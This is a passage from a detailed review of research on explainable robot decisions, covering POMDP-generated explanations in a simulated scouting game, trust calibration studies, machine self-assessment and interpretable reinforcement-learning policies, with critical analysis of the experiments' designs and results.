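The decision message can also mislead, because its opening words, "I think", make it sound like an estimate of what is probably inside. A robot that counts an injury as ten times as bad as wearing the gear could call the café dangerous even when it calculates that the café is probably safe.

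### What people still write

People write the sentence forms and the phrases for each action, observation and goal. The forms would work for any POMDP, but the phrases depend on the task, so a robot that searches for earthquake survivors would need new ones.

People also decide how to express uncertainty. Wang and colleagues drew on research into how people understand risk. In one of those studies, on medical decisions, people did better with percentages such as 67% than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", and they preferred words to numbers.

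The biggest decision is what to reveal. In the 2015 version of the game, the designers chose not to mark buildings red or green on the map or display raw sensor readings, because they wanted the information to come through the robot's messages. The teammate would therefore mostly have to do without anything the messages left out.

In a 2015 pilot study, the robot reported its decision, two sensor readings and the expected rewards, but people were still unsure what to do when a faulty camera detected no one. For the next version, the researchers wrote one set of messages that added the microphone reading and another that gave only a confidence figure. They also removed the sentences about protective gear, because a warning of danger already implies that the person should wear it.

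Small changes in wording can remove useful information too. The 2015 template for the robot's belief gave the probability that the building contained dangerous chemicals, while the 2016 template gave the robot's confidence in its overall verdict without naming the threat. In *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), people identified the robot's faulty parts 28% of the time when it gave a confidence figure and 41% of the time when it didn't.

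### When the model is wrong

A program can report its model accurately even when the model is wrong. In the café, the robot's statement that it is 71% confident matches its model but is badly misleading, because the danger is really about 71%.

The 2015 testbed paper suggests that a robot with poor sensors can limit the damage to trust by stating their error rates. This only works if those rates are correct. The robot in the café would announce that its camera misses 5% of gunmen, which would hide the camera's weakness even though this message seems the most open about it. The researchers knew that a model can be wrong in this way, because they mention that they can make the simulated robot less able by having it overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of its sensors.

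Conflicting evidence gives the teammate some protection against a faulty sensor, because it lowers the robot's confidence. After the camera reading alone, the robot was 95% confident that the café was safe, and the talk reduced this to 71%. The teammate can tell from the drop that the evidence conflicts, even though nothing in the model identifies the camera as faulty. A teammate who ignores any "safe" verdict below 75% would put on the gear. Wang and colleagues likewise expected their low-ability robot to be less confident in its wrong verdicts whenever the faulty sensor disagreed with the others.

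If the gunman stays quiet, the microphone picks up nothing informative and the protection disappears. The robot then reports 95% confidence when the correct figure is 77%, so the teammate has no reason to hesitate.

Sensor readings are less vulnerable to this problem. The robot would report that its camera detected no one but its microphone picked up suspicious talk whether the miss rate in its model was 5% or 30%. A teammate who has already met two gunmen that the camera missed can decide to pay more attention to the microphone. But the teammate then has to weigh the evidence, probably in a hurry, instead of leaving that to the robot.

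### Why this and not that?

These messages are all one-way, so the teammate can't ask about the recommendation. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reports from earlier studies that when people do ask about a robot's plan, they usually want to know why it did one thing instead of another. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. According to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions, the program can use the question as a filter, keeping only the reasons that favour the chosen action over the alternative.

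If the teammate asks why the robot called the café safe instead of dangerous, a useful answer would be that the verdict depends on the camera missing no more than about 6% of gunmen. At a higher miss rate, the readings in the example would put the chance of danger above one in three, which is where the verdict changes if an injury counts as three times as bad as the gear. Someone who has seen the camera miss two gunmen would then know to doubt the verdict, even though the robot's own figure for the miss rate is 5%. None of the six templates provides this answer, but it could be computed from the model.

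*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) presents a method for comparing a robot's policy with a person's alternative. A simulated robot searches a grid for a target in an unknown cell while its battery runs down. The person can mark places of interest for it to visit. If the robot's route seems strange, the person draws a different one, and the program turns the drawing into a fixed sequence of actions.

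The program then computes how often each policy is expected to achieve each objective, averaging over the target's possible locations and giving less weight to later achievements. Kraske and colleagues call these averages feature expectations. A policy's value is the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by the reward for that objective.

In one example, finding the target was worth 500 and visiting a marked cell was worth 3. The robot's policy scored 0.731 for the target and 0.036 for the cell, making it worth about 366. The person's route scored 0.296 and 0.684, making it worth about 150. Once the target's location was known, the person could see that their route, which reached the target by way of the marked cell, would have earned 334, compared with the robot's 270. The comparison is especially helpful here because it shows that the robot still made a good choice given what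 it knew at the time.

Kraske and colleagues left the translation into plain language to future work, but suggested a sentence stating that the robot's policy finds the target about twice as often. This sentence changes the meaning slightly, because the scores combine how often a policy finds the target with how soon. The researchers didn't test the explanations on people.

The comparison also favours the robot because its policy responds to what it observes along the way, while the person's route stays fixed. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this as a substantial limitation, since a real searcher would change direction after spotting a clue. A person might reasonably object that the fixed route does not represent their plan.

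### Deciding when to explain

The scout attaches its explanation to every recommendation. Constant explanations take time to read, and people may start to ignore them. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues) proposes that a robot should explain only when the information is valuable enough to justify interrupting.

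They estimate the value from two mismatches. The first is the difference between the reward the robot expects from its recommended route and the reward the person expects from their own. The second is the difference between the two routes, with nearby differences counting for more. The robot can't observe the person's plan, so it assumes the person still intends to follow the last recommendation they received. Designers set the weights and the cost for each task.

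Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of a treasure hunt in which drones advised a player. They rated from 1 to 5 how useful an explanation would be at various moments. The average rating was 4.16 for moments chosen by this method, 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. The first two schedules each had five explanations, so the difference between them came from timing. But these were ratings by a few observers, and they don't show that better timing improves decisions.

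*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) uses a similar trigger. The robot infers what its partner understands about the task and gives an explanation when the probability that they both understand it the same way falls below a threshold.

Such triggers have a serious weakness if the goal is calibrated trust, because they respond to disagreement between the robot and its teammate rather than to the robot's errors. When the scout's camera misses a quiet gunman, the robot predicts that the building is safe, and a teammate who trusts it expects the same. Because they agree, the robot gives no explanation when the teammate most needs a reason to doubt it.

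*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) also suggests treating explanation as an action the robot can choose. The robot would explain whenever it expected this to improve the result. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues propose a POMDP in *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems* in which the hidden state includes the person's trust and ability. The robot updates its belief about both as the person accepts or rejects advice, and chooses whether to help, whether to explain and what kind of explanation to give. Its reward increases with the progress its help produces and decreases with the mental effort that help requires of the person.

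In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested a related robot in a game about crossing a frozen lake. The robot estimated how likely each player was to comply and used this to decide when to interrupt or take control, with or without an explanation. Teams scored better with this adaptive robot than with one that followed fixed rules. The gain may have come from better-timed interventions rather than better-timed explanations, because adding explanations to an intervention didn't significantly improve scores in an earlier experiment with the same game. Most players in that experiment still preferred the robot that interrupted and explained.

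A robot that plans its explanations still relies on its own model to predict when an explanation will help. If that model estimates a 5% chance that a gunman is present, the robot will predict little benefit from giving its teammate a reason to doubt a "safe" verdict.

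## Did the robot's generated explanations improve trust and team performance?

Wang and colleagues tested the scouting robot's messages on online workers in the United States, paying each $10 for a session of up to 90 minutes. Each worker searched three towns of eight buildings each with the same robot. Some had a robot whose verdicts were always right, while others had the robot with the faulty camera, which was wrong about roughly one building in six. Workers learned whether a verdict was right when they entered the building.

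Some robots gave only their verdict. Others also gave the readings from the chemical sensor and the camera, the readings from those two sensors and the microphone, or their confidence as a percentage.

The results appeared in two papers in 2016. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* analysed 140 people in six groups and left out the two-sensor message. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* analysed 202 people in all eight groups. For the faulty robot, both papers report the same averages in the conditions they share, apart from rounding, and the trust ratings match to the second decimal. The papers evidently describe many of the same people, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

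### Four versions of the faulty robot

| Faulty robot | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Reported understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
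| Wrong verdicts followed (of 4) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Right verdicts rejected (of 20) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming the robot was wrong at four of the 24 buildings. They are approximate because people who died and had to restart a town made extra decisions.

The three-sensor and confidence messages improved both trust and team performance. People who received either one completed nearly all their missions, while people who received no explanation completed about half. They also made more correct decisions, trusted the robot more and felt they understood it better. All of these differences were statistically significant. The two-sensor message made no significant difference to any of these measures, and the three-sensor and confidence messages did not differ significantly from each other.

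Compliance didn't change significantly, so measuring it alone would have shown little of the improvement. According to the estimates, people without an explanation followed more than half of the wrong verdicts and rejected more than a fifth of the right ones. People who saw the confidence figure followed about a quarter of the wrong verdicts and rejected about one in 25 of the right ones. Over-trust and under-trust both fell, whereas RoboLeader's one-line reason had reduced only over-trust.

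Someone who obeyed the faulty robot at every door would have been right 83% of the time. People without an explanation did worse than that, so their own judgement subtracted from the robot's, while people with either helpful message did better than the robot alone. (Blind obedience would still have been a poor strategy in the game, where following a wrong verdict was fatal.)

With the perfect robot, the explanations had no significant effect on any measure. There was little to improve, since people already followed 93.4% of its verdicts without an explanation. They followed 93.0% with the three-sensor message and 87.8% with the confidence figure. The last drop may be due to chance, but one would expect a drop if a robot that is always right repeatedly reports less than full confidence.

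### When a message can change a decision

The two-sensor message contained true and relevant information about the robot, but it didn't help because the robot gave the same report when it was wrong as when it was right. It reported no chemicals and no gunmen both at buildings that were safe and at buildings where the camera had missed a gunman. After a few deaths, a person could work out that the camera was unreliable, but they still couldn't tell which "safe" verdicts to doubt.

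The microphone could distinguish the two cases because it might pick up a friendly conversation in one building and a suspicious one in the other. The confidence figure distinguished them indirectly, because it dropped when the readings conflicted.

Let *c* be the time the gear takes, *L* the time lost by entering a dangerous building without it, and *p* the person's estimate of the chance of danger. If the gear gives full protection, it's worth wearing when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. In general, a message can improve the decision only if it can move the person's estimate from one side of *c*/*L* to the other.

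If the gear costs 60 seconds and a restart 600, that point is again 10%.

Suppose the faulty robot calls 12 buildings safe and four of them contain gunmen. Someone who has learned this estimates a 33% chance of danger at each one and should wear the gear at all 12. The two-sensor message never changes that estimate, so the decision stays the same.

If the microphone picks up suspicious talk at all four dangerous buildings and friendly talk at the other eight, the estimated chance of danger at each building becomes 100% or 0%. The person can then skip the gear at eight doors and save 480 seconds. But if one of the four gunmen sounds friendly, one of the nine friendly-sounding buildings is dangerous. The message then lowers the estimate for those nine by two-thirds, to about 11%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the person should still wear the gear at every door and saves no time.

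The expected saving per verdict is

V = min(*c*, *pL*) − Σₘ P(*m*) × min(*c*, *p*ₘ*L*)

where *p*ₘ is the chance of danger after message *m*. Each "min" picks the cheaper of wearing the gear and taking the risk. With the perfect microphone, V is 60 − (1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 0), or 40 seconds for each of the 12 verdicts. With the microphone that misses one gunman, V is zero.

By the same arithmetic, these delays mean that a person should wear the gear whenever the robot is less than 90% confident that a building is safe, provided its confidence is accurate. The 75% cut-off that Wang and colleagues give as an example would be right if a restart caused a delay of only 240 seconds.

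People don't necessarily calculate like this. If they did, those who received the two-sensor message would have worn the gear at every "safe" building once they understood the fault, but they evidently didn't. Wang and colleagues point out that the missions had a time limit, and constant caution would have used up much of it. In their 2015 pilot study, people who received the two-sensor message from the faulty robot said they understood the robot better (5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.2 without the message), but they didn't complete significantly more missions.

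### Equal trust in unequal robots

The stated aim of the 2016 papers is calibrated trust. The decisions in the table fit that aim well, but a comparison with the perfect robot shows that the trust ratings don't.

| Reported trust (1–7) | Faulty robot | Perfect robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.31 | 6.39 | 2.08 |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 6.57 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 6.18 | 0.03 |

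Without explanations, people rated the robot that was never wrong much higher than the one that was wrong at one building in six. With the confidence figure, they rated the two almost the same. If calibrated trust means that ratings follow reliability, the confidence figure removed that calibration.

Wang and colleagues wrote in their pilot paper that explanations should not make the faulty robot seem more trustworthy. A year later, when the robot's messages did have that effect, they suggested that people may have rated the robot higher because the explanations made it more useful. Unlike the excuse that Dzindolet's students read, the robot's messages helped people work out which of its verdicts to reject.

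This reply is reasonable up to a point. Participants rated whether the robot was capable of its job and could improve the team's performance, and a faulty robot that signals its doubtful verdicts does improve performance. People who saw the confidence figure made 91.9% correct decisions with the faulty robot and 87.8% with the perfect one, so for them the two robots were about equally good to work with. The ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear.

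But this reply implies that the rating doesn't measure trust in the robot's verdicts. Someone who gives a robot 6.15 out of 7 because its warnings are helpful may keep trusting it when the warnings fail, for example when a gunman stays quiet and the robot is 95% confident in a wrong verdict. The experiment could have tested this by removing the messages in the last town and counting how many wrong verdicts people then followed. Without such a test, the results support the claim that people make calibrated decisions while the messages are working, but provide little evidence about what people would do when they aren't.

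The understanding ratings have a similar problem. People who received no explanation rated their understanding of the perfect robot at 5.82 and of the faulty one at 3.66. People seem to feel they understand a robot when things go well. Wang and colleagues were concerned that the confidence figure also raised these ratings, because a percentage doesn't show how the robot reaches its verdict.

### Two waves and some missing people

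The researchers recruited the eight groups in two waves. In the first, they assigned 30 people to each of four groups, which received either no explanation or the two-sensor message. After that message failed, they recruited 25 people for each of the other four groups, which received either the three-sensor message or the confidence figure. The important comparison, between no explanation and a helpful one, is therefore between people recruited at different times, and random assignment within each wave doesn't rule out differences between the waves.

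The perfect robot's verdicts were always right, so a message should have made little difference to the missions. Yet people who got no explanation in the first wave completed 77.4% of their missions with this robot. In the second wave, people completed 91.7% with the three-sensor message and 94.7% with the confidence figure. These differences weren't significant. The messages may have helped a little even with this robot, or the second wave may have had better players.

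Missing data may also have biased the results. The larger paper excluded 18 people who skipped questions or left the game, all from groups that received explanations. The 2015 pilot appears to describe the first wave, and it included everyone who took part. If so, all 18 were in the groups that received the two messages that worked, and those groups would have lost nearly a fifth of their participants. If those who left were the ones who kept dying in the game, the averages for the remaining participants look better than they should.

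This probably can't explain the whole result. Each helpful message was assigned to 25 people, and the smallest groups that either paper reports are 19 for the confidence figure and 18 for the three-sensor message. If every missing person had failed all three missions, the success rates with the faulty robot would fall from 97% to about 74% for the confidence figure and from 94% to about 67% for the three-sensor message. Both are still above the 52% for no explanation. The true effect could be considerably smaller than the published one, but it would be surprising if there were none.

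The numbers also contain small inconsistencies. The group sizes in the smaller paper add up to 142 rather than 140, and that paper excluded 20 people while the larger one excluded 18. None of this changes the conclusions much, but some groups had only around 20 people, so a couple of people matter more than they would in a big study.

### Trust from one mission to the next

In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues looked at how trust changed during the game, using data from 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. The group sizes suggest that these are the same people as in the 2016 study, so the analysis is best read as a closer look at that study's data.

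The researchers wanted to find behaviour from which a robot could infer its teammate's trust without asking. One sign was whether people followed the robot's advice at the first building of a new mission. Those who did had reported more trust at the end of the previous mission than those who ignored it.

People who ignored the robot's wrong verdict and then followed its next, correct one reported more trust in it than people with any other pattern of responses, including those who followed both verdicts. Trust did not differ significantly among the other patterns, whether people had followed the wrong verdict or ignored the correct one.

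The number of correct decisions also predicted trust better than the number of verdicts people followed:

| Correlation with reported trust | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts followed | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Share of correct decisions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on whether people can tell when the robot is right than on how often they think it is right. That would support their earlier reply about usefulness.

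However, the correlation may partly reflect a difference between groups. The analysis pools people who received different messages, and those who received the helpful ones both made better decisions and reported more trust. Or people who are doing well may just rate everything higher. The correlation within each group would help show whether knowing when the robot is right produces trust, but the paper doesn't report it.

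### Wheels, a dog's head and a promise to improve

A study of the robot's appearance provided a better test of the confidence figure. Wang and colleagues had 61 students at a US military college each complete eight missions of 15 buildings, and told them at the start of every mission that the robot was new. The robot was wrong at three of the 15 buildings. Half of the robots gave a confidence figure, half looked like a dog instead of an ordinary robot on wheels, and half admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it.

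Every student worked with both robots that gave explanations and robots that didn't, in varying order, so the comparison doesn't depend on who was recruited when or which group lost people. The participants were also new, so this counts as a real replication, unlike the two 2016 papers.

The time penalties were different as well. Using the gear took 40 seconds in all, and an injury carried a 180-second penalty instead of the loss of the whole town, so the gear was worth wearing when the chance of danger was above 40/180, or about 22%. Wearing it at every door would have used up the ten-minute limit. A student who thought every "safe" verdict was 80% reliable would have put the danger at 20% and gone in without the gear. That estimate is close enough to the cut-off for even a slightly informative message to change the decision.

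| Robot wrong at 3 of 15 buildings | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Wrong verdicts followed (of 3) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Right verdicts rejected (of 12) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The last two rows are again calculated from the averages. Without an explanation, students followed practically every wrong verdict. With the confidence figure, they followed about one in three wrong verdicts, and they didn't reject more of the correct ones.

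The figure significantly lowered compliance here, whereas in 2016 compliance had, if anything, risen. This makes sense because, without explanations, the online workers in 2016 had followed the robot less often than it was right, while the students here had followed theirs more often than it was right. Information about the individual building moved both groups' compliance toward the robot's actual accuracy.

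When the robot explained its decisions, students trusted it more but followed it less often. Their reported understanding of the robot rose from 2.75 to 3.65, although they were worse at naming its faulty parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who saw the percentage relied on it and stopped wondering where it came from, while those without it had to work out the fault themselves. The study had no perfect robot, so it can't show whether trust ratings again failed to separate good robots from bad ones.

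The robot's appearance significantly affected trust only after the first mission, when students rated their trust in the wheeled robot at 4.39 and in the robot dog at 3.58, perhaps because wheels suggest better sensors. The researchers had expected people to trust the dog more, as they would a real dog. Appearance had no significant effect on trust from the second mission onward, and it never significantly affected decisions.

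The promise to learn didn't significantly change trust or decisions either. Among robots that gave no explanations, those that made the promise received slightly higher trust ratings (3.13 versus 2.86). Among robots that gave explanations, the promise made no difference. Students couldn't see whether a robot kept its promise, because they worked with each robot for only one mission.

Later work also found that a robot's performance affects trust most. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. Their trust rose quickly after a success and fell sharply after a failure. The robot's facial and audio expressions after an error repaired some of the lost trust, mostly when it was delivering things and only partly when it was gathering information.

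### Machines that report their own competence

The scout's confidence figure is a simple case of what engineers call machine self-assessment, a machine's estimate of how well it will do. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from explanation in the usual sense. An explanation of a route would give the robot's reason for turning left, whereas a self-assessment takes the robot's method of choosing routes as given and estimates whether that method is good enough for the job.

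In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abandon the task. Before some tasks, the robot simulated the trip 100 times and compared the rewards of the good runs with the losses of the bad ones. It then reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the researchers replaced these reports with random ones.

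Teams failed less often with the real reports than with none, which may be partly because people gave up more often. Teams lost 3 points for giving up and 5 for failing, so if the only alternative was to let the robot drive, giving up was the better choice when the chance of failure was above 60%. Fewer failures are therefore an improvement only if people gave up on the right tasks.

The robot's reports didn't significantly raise trust, unlike the scout's, but the robot's actual driving raised it a lot. Conlon and colleagues suspect people rated how well the robot drove and ignored how well it judged itself.

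The most worrying result is that people tended to follow the robot's confidence reports even when these were random. They took over when its stated confidence was low and let it drive when its stated confidence was high. A bad self-assessment can therefore cause either over-trust or under-trust, and people may not notice in time.

In a related study that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 online participants approved or cancelled trips by a delivery vehicle that had to avoid a pursuer. Some received a report on the likely outcome, some a report on the quality of the vehicle's planning method, some both and some neither. Those who received both reports performed best, but they trusted the vehicle only slightly more than the other groups did. The researchers take this small difference as a sign that trust was well calibrated, since the task was hard and the vehicle often failed. That's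 plausible, but the difference could also be small because the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough to differences in trust.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared a good self-assessment with a poor one. People worked with two programs that labelled pictures of animals and vehicles. Both programs were right about 80% of the time and could ask for help. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence, but such probabilities are often high for wrong labels too. The other had a second neural network, trained to output 1 when the label was right and 0 when it was wrong.

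| First round, 50 pictures | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Both kinds of mistake fell by about half. Reported trust was about 34% higher with the trained version, and 52% higher in a second round with new participants. Since the two programs labelled pictures equally well, people trusted the trained one more because it was better at indicating when it would fail, as with the scout. Warmsley and colleagues call the extra trust a by-product of calibration. Their evidence comes from only 16 engineers and scientists at one company, all with experience of AI. Unlike the scout's teammate, who can't see through the door, these participants could usually see for themselves what was in the picture.

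A self-assessment can also be accurate on average but still useless. A robot that is right about four out of five buildings could truthfully report 80% confidence at every building, but that would help no more than the two-sensor message did.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking self-assessments with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A scout that is 95% confident in a wrong "safe" verdict scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and one that is 71% confident scores about 0.50. The robot that always reports 80% would average 0.16, and one that reports 100% for every right verdict and 0% for every wrong one would score 0.

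The score requires a record of real outcomes, which a robot in a new town lacks. Until the robot has that record, it assesses itself mostly from its own model of the task, including any errors in that model. Israelsen and colleagues compare such a robot to people who are too incompetent to recognise their incompetence.

A robot with some experience can at least test its model against that experience. Suppose the scout's model puts the camera's miss rate at 5%, and the camera has missed three of the last ten gunmen. If the model were right, three or more misses would happen only about 1% of the time, so the robot would have good reason to lower its confidence. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* applies this idea during a task. The robot measures how unexpected its observations are and issues a new report on its competence when that measure passes a threshold.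 This also addresses a weakness that Conlon and colleagues saw in their own method, which is that a report given at the start of a long task goes out of date.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) examined whether agents that act in physical or simulated environments can judge their own performance. It found that current models do this too poorly for people to rely on the agents' self-assessments when deciding how much to trust them. The self-assessments may still help people choose which actions to check.

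## Do generated explanations help when the agent has learned its behaviour?

The POMDP scout could explain itself because its designers had given it a model with numbers people can understand, such as how often the camera misses a gunman. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no such model. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trying actions and coming to prefer those that have led to more reward. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent never estimates how likely a gunman is or what its actions will lead to.

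Many such agents store Q-values instead. A Q-value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes a certain action in a certain situation. A scout that treats each building as a separate problem can correct the Q-value of its verdict after each result:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −3 when its teammate is injured and −1 when the teammate wears the gear. Its sensors pick up no chemicals, no gunman and some suspicious talk. For these readings, its Q-value is −0.4 for calling the building safe and −1 for calling it dangerous, so it calls the building safe. A hidden gunman then injures the teammate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-value for "safe" drops to −0.4 + 0.1 × (−3 + 0.4), or −0.66. This is still above −1, so the robot would make the same mistake again. After three such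 injuries in total, the value falls to about −1.1, and the robot would call the building dangerous.

The robot never learns that its camera is poor. Its Q-value of −0.66 combines the chance of danger with the penalty for an injury, and the policy doesn't separate the two. The robot could report the Q-value, but that would be little use to someone standing at the door. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), non-experts rated explanations based on an action's probability of success higher than technical ones based on Q-values. In larger problems, a neural network computes the values from thousands or millions of weights, which would mean nothing to a teammate.

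### Trees that are the policy and trees that imitate it

A decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, is much easier to read than a neural network. Topin, Milani and colleagues, in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, describe a common approach in which developers train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its choices. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) warn in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* that such a tree may only approximate the network's policy.

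A program can easily detect when the tree and the network choose different actions, but it is harder to detect when they choose the same action for different reasons. Suppose the gunmen in the training towns usually hid in buildings with dark windows. The network might classify a building as dangerous because of its windows, while a tree with no test for windows attributes the classification to the microphone.

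Developers can avoid this by training the tree itself, so that the explanation comes from whatever chose the action. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments. If a test asks whether a suspicion score is above 0.5, moving the cut-off to 0.501 will usually change nothing, so training has no direction to follow. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, overcome this with trees that respond to small adjustments. Each test in such a tree gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no:

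y = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(w·x − b)))

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* their weights, *b* the cut-off and *k* the steepness. With a single input of 0.6, a weight of 1, a cut-off of 0.5 and a steepness of 10, the test gives 0.73, a fairly confident yes. Moving the cut-off slightly now changes the result slightly. After training, developers replace each soft test with a hard one.

That replacement can change what the agent does, so Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, used hard tests during training as well. They then removed branches that no situation could reach. Their agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. In two kitchens, the trees averaged 315 and 171 points with simulated partners, while neural networks averaged 403 and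 295. A readable policy may therefore perform worse, although the networks were also trained with a different method, which may account for part of the gap.

### From a path to a sentence

Suppose the learning scout's policy is a tree with two tests. It first asks whether the chemical sensor detected anything, and if not, whether the camera detected a gunman. A program follows the tests that led to the verdict and puts the answers into a template:

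| Chemicals? | Gunman on camera? | Generated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | This building is dangerous because my sensor detected chemicals. |
| No | Yes | This building is dangerous because my camera detected a gunman. |
| No | No | This building is safe because I detected no chemicals and no gunman. |

After the third injury in the earlier example, the tree gains a test for suspicious talk picked up by the microphone, which applies when the chemical sensor and camera detect nothing. By comparing the old and new trees, the program can also explain that the robot has learned to call a building dangerous when there is suspicious talk, even if the camera detects no one. After the first two injuries, the Q-values had changed but the tree hadn't, so an accurate message at that point would be that the robot has updated its estimates but would still give the same verdict.

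A sentence like this is short because it mentions only the tests on one path, but what it leaves out can matter. Before the tree gains its microphone test, its "safe" sentence is faithful to the policy, which ignores the talk. But the sentence is no more helpful than the POMDP robot's two-sensor message, which was the same whether the robot's verdict was right or wrong.

### Forty-five buildings and five mistakes

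Pynadath, Gurney and Wang tested explanations of both kinds in a new version of the scouting game (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, 2022). *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes the experiment and analyses data from 159 participants. Each participant searched 45 locations with one of three robots. The first robot gave only its verdict. The second added a reason from the path through its decision tree, such as traces of dangerous chemicals. The third gave the reason and also reported what it had learned from the result. After misjudging the unemployment office, for example, it said that it had updated its model but would give the same recommendation for the same readings.

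People who received both explanations followed the robot significantly more often and made significantly more correct decisions than the other two groups. The extra compliance seems to have come from following its advice to go in without protective gear. Gurney and colleagues don't give the size of either difference. The type of explanation accounted for 15% of the variation in how people rated the robot's ability, but the analysis doesn't show which type raised the ratings.

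*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that every participant's robot made the same five mistakes in the same order, two of them deadly and three harmless. Someone who always obeyed the robot would therefore have made 40 correct decisions out of 45. The average participant made only 29.4, so they must have rejected more than ten of the robot's 40 correct verdicts, even if they followed all five wrong ones.

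Under-trust was clearly the bigger problem, so people could make more correct decisions just by following the robot more often. If they followed an extra 10% of its verdicts, chosen at random, they would make about 3.5 more correct decisions. The higher compliance could therefore explain the gain even if nobody became better at recognising the robot's errors. The experiment also didn't include a less reliable robot, so it can't show whether the same messages would lead people to follow a bad one.

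The reports about learning affected people's decisions, even though the robot's promise to learn from its mistakes had made no difference in Wang and colleagues' earlier study with students. This time, people stayed with the same robot for 45 buildings, and its reports were specific enough to check. But no group received the reports about learning without the reasons, so it is unclear whether the reports would have worked alone.

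The data also cast doubt on what questionnaires measure. People who followed the robot's advice immediately after its first mistake complied nearly 19 percentage points more often for the rest of the game. But each additional point on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust others predicted about 5 percentage points less compliance. Although the robot made the same mistakes for everyone, people rated it about 0.1 points more benevolent on a seven-point scale for each additional correct decision they made themselves. An explanation that improves people's results may therefore raise their trust ratings even if it doesn't change their view of the robot's reasoning.

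### One policy in four formats

A designer can show people the agent's whole policy instead of explaining one action at a time. Tambwekar and Gombolay examined which format works best, using a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a one-minute video of the car, followed by four short clips. After each clip, participants chose the car's next moves from five options. They then repeated the task with an explanation that gave the complete policy in one of four formats: a tree, a paragraph generated from the tree with a template, a simplified version of that paragraph, or a program of if-else statements.

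People predicted the car's behaviour best with the tree. Those given the tree got an estimated 1.1 more of the four predictions right than those given the paragraph, and 1.3 more than those given the simplified text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and both texts and the tree as easier to use than the program. The format made no significant difference to trust.

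The tree may have an advantage because it lets people skip whatever doesn't apply. With three tests on each path, the policy has eight possible endings. Someone using the tree reaches the right one by answering three questions, while someone using a paragraph has to find the relevant clause among all eight. Prose may seem friendlier just because people are used to reading it.

The best format also depended on the reader. The tree and the program compared more favourably with text among people with more experience in computer science, while the simplified text did relatively better among those with little. Only 46 participants reported any computer science experience, so the overall result doesn't show that a tree suits everyone.

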